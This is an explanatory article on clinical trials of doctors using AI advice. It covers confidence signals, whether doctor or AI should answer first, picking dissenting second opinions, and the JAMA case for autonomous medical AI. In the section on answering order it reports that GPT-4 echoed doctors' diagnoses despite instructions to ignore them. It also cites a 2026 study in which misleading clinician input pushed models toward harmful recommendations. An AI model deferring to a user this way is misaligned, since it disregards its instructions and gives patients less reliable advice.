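The doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered scores by an adjusted 14 points in the team's earlier trial, so signals like these might recover about half of such a loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Doctors couldn't have used a general accuracy figure to identify which three cases contained errors, so the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, but the trial didn't test the two signals separately.

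The trial's abstract gives a single average for all six cases, so it doesn't separate the signals' effect when the advice was wrong from their effect when it was right. This matters because half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose the signals raised scores by 20 points in the cases with wrong advice but lowered them by 5 points in the others, because doctors became suspicious of some right advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. In a hospital where only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the same signals would lower the average score by nearly 4 points.

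Another problem is that the traffic light comes from other language models. They had a good chance of spotting the errors in the study because the researchers had put those errors in themselves. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may make it too, and the doctor would then see a green light on wrong advice. Right advice that the other models wouldn't have reached could get a red light.

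### Who should answer first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues changed the order of work and instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's. The model listed each possible diagnosis, marked whether the doctor, the model or both had suggested it, and gave the evidence for and against it.

Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis before they answered. Others first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them.

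| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis after answering | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before answering | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, a statistically significant difference.

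The benefit of having the AI at all is less certain than the table suggests. The "without AI" scores are doctors' first answers, given before the same doctors saw the AI's analysis, so they got a second look at each case as well as advice. Everett and colleagues credit their tailored system for the improvement, and ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped doctors with the same cases in the 2024 trial. But about a third of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

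Nobody planted errors in the AI's advice, and the AI was better than the doctors, so the trial mainly tested whether doctors would accept good advice. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor pasted in her answers first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI sometimes followed the doctor despite instructions to disregard her answer. A doctor who tells a system what she thinks will therefore get fewer surprising suggestions from it, and its agreement will be weaker evidence that she is right.

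Newer models have the same weakness. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 61 cases, adding either an expert's view or a deliberately misleading one. A clinician's opinion could push the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. So if a doctor records her own view first, she should do so where the system can't read it.

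It isn't obvious that a doctor should record her own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. The skin-disease study found that people who saw the advice first deferred to it more, and Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that this was true even of physicians. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that making people decide first can lower their acceptance of AI advice whether or not it is right, whereas a persuasive explanation raises it. Deciding first would therefore protect a doctor from a weak system but reduce the benefit she gets from a strong one.

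In an emergency, medical providers may form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, even if no rule requires it. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 providers 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Providers made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than with no AI support, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already made an initial decision, and it didn't slow them down. A summary alone was not clearly better than no support, or clearly worse than a summary with a recommendation.

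### Sending the question to a likely dissenter

A doctor who still can't decide might ask a colleague. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) propose using a computer to look for the colleague most likely to disagree with the AI's recommendation. Their method is for AI systems that learned from experts' past judgements.

It works by imagining that one expert's past judgements had counted slightly more when the system was trained, and calculating how the prediction for the current patient would change:

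influence of expert h on case x = ∂P(yes | x) / ∂ε

Here ε is the small extra weight given to that expert. If the system's answer is yes, the method picks the expert whose extra weight would push the prediction furthest towards no. If no expert's extra weight would push it towards no, the method suggests no one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this method on 98 sets of medical images that six doctors had each rated for quality. Where the doctors had disagreed with each other, 72% of the method's picks disagreed with the AI, compared with 64% for a simpler method that modeled each doctor separately. The test used old ratings, so no doctor received a second opinion, and it didn't measure whether the doctors who disagreed with the AI were right.

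A second opinion from a known sceptic also needs careful interpretation. In the X-ray example, the system has a 69% chance of being right after the doctor disagrees with it. We assume that the second expert's errors are independent too. An ordinary colleague is right 80% of the time, while the sceptic rejects 90% of wrong recommendations but also 40% of right ones.

| Second opinion from | Chance the system is right if she supports it | Chance the system is right if she rejects it |
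|---|---|---|
| An ordinary colleague | 90% | 36% |
| The sceptic | 93% | 50% |

The sceptic's support is slightly more convincing than the colleague's, but her rejection leaves the question completely open.

A doctor who finds the system's advice counterintuitive already disagrees with it, so she may learn more from someone who is likely to agree with the system and can explain why. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that their method can also find that person. Someone likely to disagree with the system would be more useful when the doctor and the system agree, because nobody has yet looked for a mistake.

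### A surprising prescription, step by step

These ideas can be combined into one procedure. In a hypothetical case, a woman's blood pressure stays high although she takes three drugs for it, and her doctor plans to raise the dose of one of them. A program recommends adding spironolactone instead. The doctor knows it mainly as a heart failure drug, and knows that it can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone with weak kidneys.

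1. **Record her own view.** Before opening the recommendation, she notes that she would raise the dose, why, and how sure she is. She doesn't type this into the program.
2. **Ask what evidence would settle the matter.** She asks why anyone would give this drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and what would show that her patient is a suitable one. She also asks what would make the drug unsafe for this patient.
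3. **Look for that evidence outside the program.** A treatment guideline tells her that some people with stubborn high blood pressure make too much aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and that spironolactone blocks it. Blood tests can measure the hormone, and also the patient's potassium and kidney function. Asking the program whether it is sure wouldn't count.
4. **Refer the question if she can't get the evidence.** If the tests are unclear, she sends the case to a specialist. She describes both options without revealing which one came from the program, so that the specialist's opinion of AI doesn't affect the answer.
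5. **Log the outcome.** She records what she chose and the patient's blood pressure and potassium a month later.

No trial has tested the whole procedure, and the support for its parts is uneven:

| Step | Support from trials |
|---|---|
| Record her own view | Mixed. Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference, and seeing the AI first did better for diagnosis and next steps |
| Ask what would settle it | No direct test |
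| Look outside the program | Indirect. Ratings from other AI models seemed to help in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, but they aren't the same as a blood test |
| Refer | No test with patients or with doctors' decisions |
| Log the outcome | Tentative, from comparing different experiments |

The support for logging comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed 74 earlier studies, most of which never told participants whether their decisions were right. People tended to work better with AI in the studies that gave this feedback, though this finding is tentative. Explanations were associated with good results when people also got feedback, and with bad results when they didn't. But the studies differed in many other ways, so only an experiment that varied the feedback could show that it was the cause.

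Apart from any gain in accuracy, the first step gives the doctor a record of her initial view, which she needs to learn how often she was right when she disagreed with the program. An independent first reading may also protect her if a jury later judges her decision.

One doctor would need a long time to log enough disagreements with the program to judge how often it is right. If it is right in 14 of her first 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A department that pooled its doctors' logs would learn sooner. Even pooled logs can mislead, because if the woman's blood pressure falls on spironolactone, nobody knows whether the higher dose would have worked just as well.

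The full procedure also takes too long for a radiologist with three minutes per patient, so a department would have to reserve it for surprising recommendations where a mistake would do serious harm. A lawyer can follow the same steps with court decisions in place of blood tests. A commander with ten minutes may get no further than the second step. If he can't get the evidence and has nobody to ask, he has to compare the harm of wrongly following the recommendation with the harm of wrongly rejecting it.

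### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that improving the doctor's check may be a waste of effort. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes its case in three steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases.
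2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. A doctor who steps in to correct its errors will then tend to make the results worse.

They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some, and perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

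Two of the four authors could profit if they are right. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a good reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

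Some of the comparisons are unfair to doctors. In one, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. But many of those cases would normally go to a specialist.

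The authors also treat old studies inconsistently. They dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, epocrates reports. Yet they rely on the 2024 trial, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who used it. GPT-4 is also old, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with the model alone was only exploratory. Newer models would presumably do even better, which supports the authors' argument, but that wouldn't show how much a doctor's review would harm those models' results.

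Their best evidence may be a 2023 trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way.

### Three replies

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that doctors stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that he doubted anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also asked whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. The AMA's new framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and overseeing the responsible use of technology among doctors' lasting responsibilities.

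This reply mostly avoids the JAMA argument, which is about who should make particular decisions. A patient may well need a doctor to explain a diagnosis and help choose a treatment, but that doesn't show the doctor should be able to overrule a more accurate diagnosis. The AMA represents doctors, so it too has an interest in the answer.

A stronger objection, from Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that many of the studies measure steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, often with simulated patients. Decades of work on improving hospitals have shown that patients don't always do better when these measures improve. Before AI replaces anyone, Ranji wants comparisons that measure patients' health, their experience and any unintended harm.

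The third reply accepts much of the criticism of the human check but draws a different lesson. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ, describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have unnecessary and potentially harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool was right.

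Regulators recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes a busy doctor can both care for her patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors. They argue that she is not a failsafe, and that relying on her as one shifts responsibility for safety from the developer to her.

Emanuel and the BMJ authors therefore agree that the check often fails, but this alone doesn't justify removing the doctor. If she misses most of an AI system's errors, a hospital could let the system work alone or refuse to use it until the developer has made it safer, depending on how good it is. The hospital could also give her what she needs to check the system. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical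 way to intervene.

### What happens when people check a better system

The third step in the JAMA paper rests largely on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as differences in standard deviations, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

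| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The last row supports Emanuel and his co-authors. When the AI system was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse, on average, than the system's alone. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a person improves on a more accurate system only if most of her overrides are right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People judging hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with it.

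But this is an average of very different results, so it can't show that review will do harm in a particular clinic. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and few of them involved doctors. In over 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance, and those had too few results to settle whether this works better. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average, which is a reason to be cautious about the traffic light.

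A later meta-analysis by Liu and others covered 52 health-care studies. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI. Medical Economics quotes the review as finding that the teams did not outperform AI alone. This doesn't show that clinicians make the AI's results worse, which the JAMA authors' argument requires. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

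Both analyses give good reason to offer AI to a doctor who would otherwise work alone, but neither supports the AMA's assumption that a doctor's involvement makes AI safer.

### Better notes but similar recoveries in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Most of the staff who treat patients there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often can't consult a senior colleague. Of 103 officers, 52 had a language model that read their notes during each consultation and commented automatically. The other 51 used the same records system without it.

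Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations found the notes better with AI. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients when officers had AI and 2.0% when they didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

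This trial makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, so Ranji goes a little too far in citing it as a case where the process improved and the outcome didn't. Most patients get better whatever a clinic does, so there were few failures to prevent, and the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

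The trial's most relevant finding for counterintuitive advice concerns its red alerts, which the system raised when it judged that something in the officer's notes was wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them:

| Experts' view of the advice | | What the officer did | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed it partly | 573 |
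| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. This is rare evidence from ordinary practice about mostly sound advice that contradicted a professional, and it suggests that the officers wasted much of that advice. However, the experts were strict. At least 484 of the 716 responses they found unjustified came from officers who had followed the advice fully or in part. The experts were also judging from records, whereas an officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test.

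The JAMA researchers could argue that the AI would have helped patients more if the officers hadn't ignored so much of its advice. Ranji could reply that better decisions on paper might not have changed the patients' recovery. The trial can't settle this because no group of patients received care from the AI alone.

### Where a hospital could drop the check

The evidence supports dropping the human check sooner for some tasks than for others. Adjusting insulin is a good candidate because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, and the next dose can correct it. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes without a doctor approving each dose. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

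The 2023 insulin trial compared AI with ordinary care, so it could not show whether a doctor's approval of each dose adds anything. To test that, a trial would have to compare patient outcomes when the AI works alone with outcomes when a doctor reviews the same AI's doses.

A hospital could also drop the check only for scans that an AI system finds suspicious. It could order a harmless follow-up test for those without asking a doctor to agree, while still requiring a doctor to review scans that the system calls normal. That would protect patients from a doctor who wrongly dismisses an alarm. It makes sense only if the follow-up test is cheap and false alarms are rare enough that the hospital doesn't end up testing everyone.

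Dropping the human check is much harder to justify when people are slow to discover the system's mistake or can't undo it. Both problems usually arise in choosing chemotherapy and in attacking a building. In law, a client can lose a case before anyone notices a bad argument, and a court will still expect a lawyer to take responsibility for it.

Dropping the check would also leave no one with the responsibility the doctor now has. According to epocrates, American insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and liability rules are based on a person supervising. A hospital that removed the doctor would have to track the system's results itself, decide when to switch it off, and agree with the developer on who pays when the system injures a patient.
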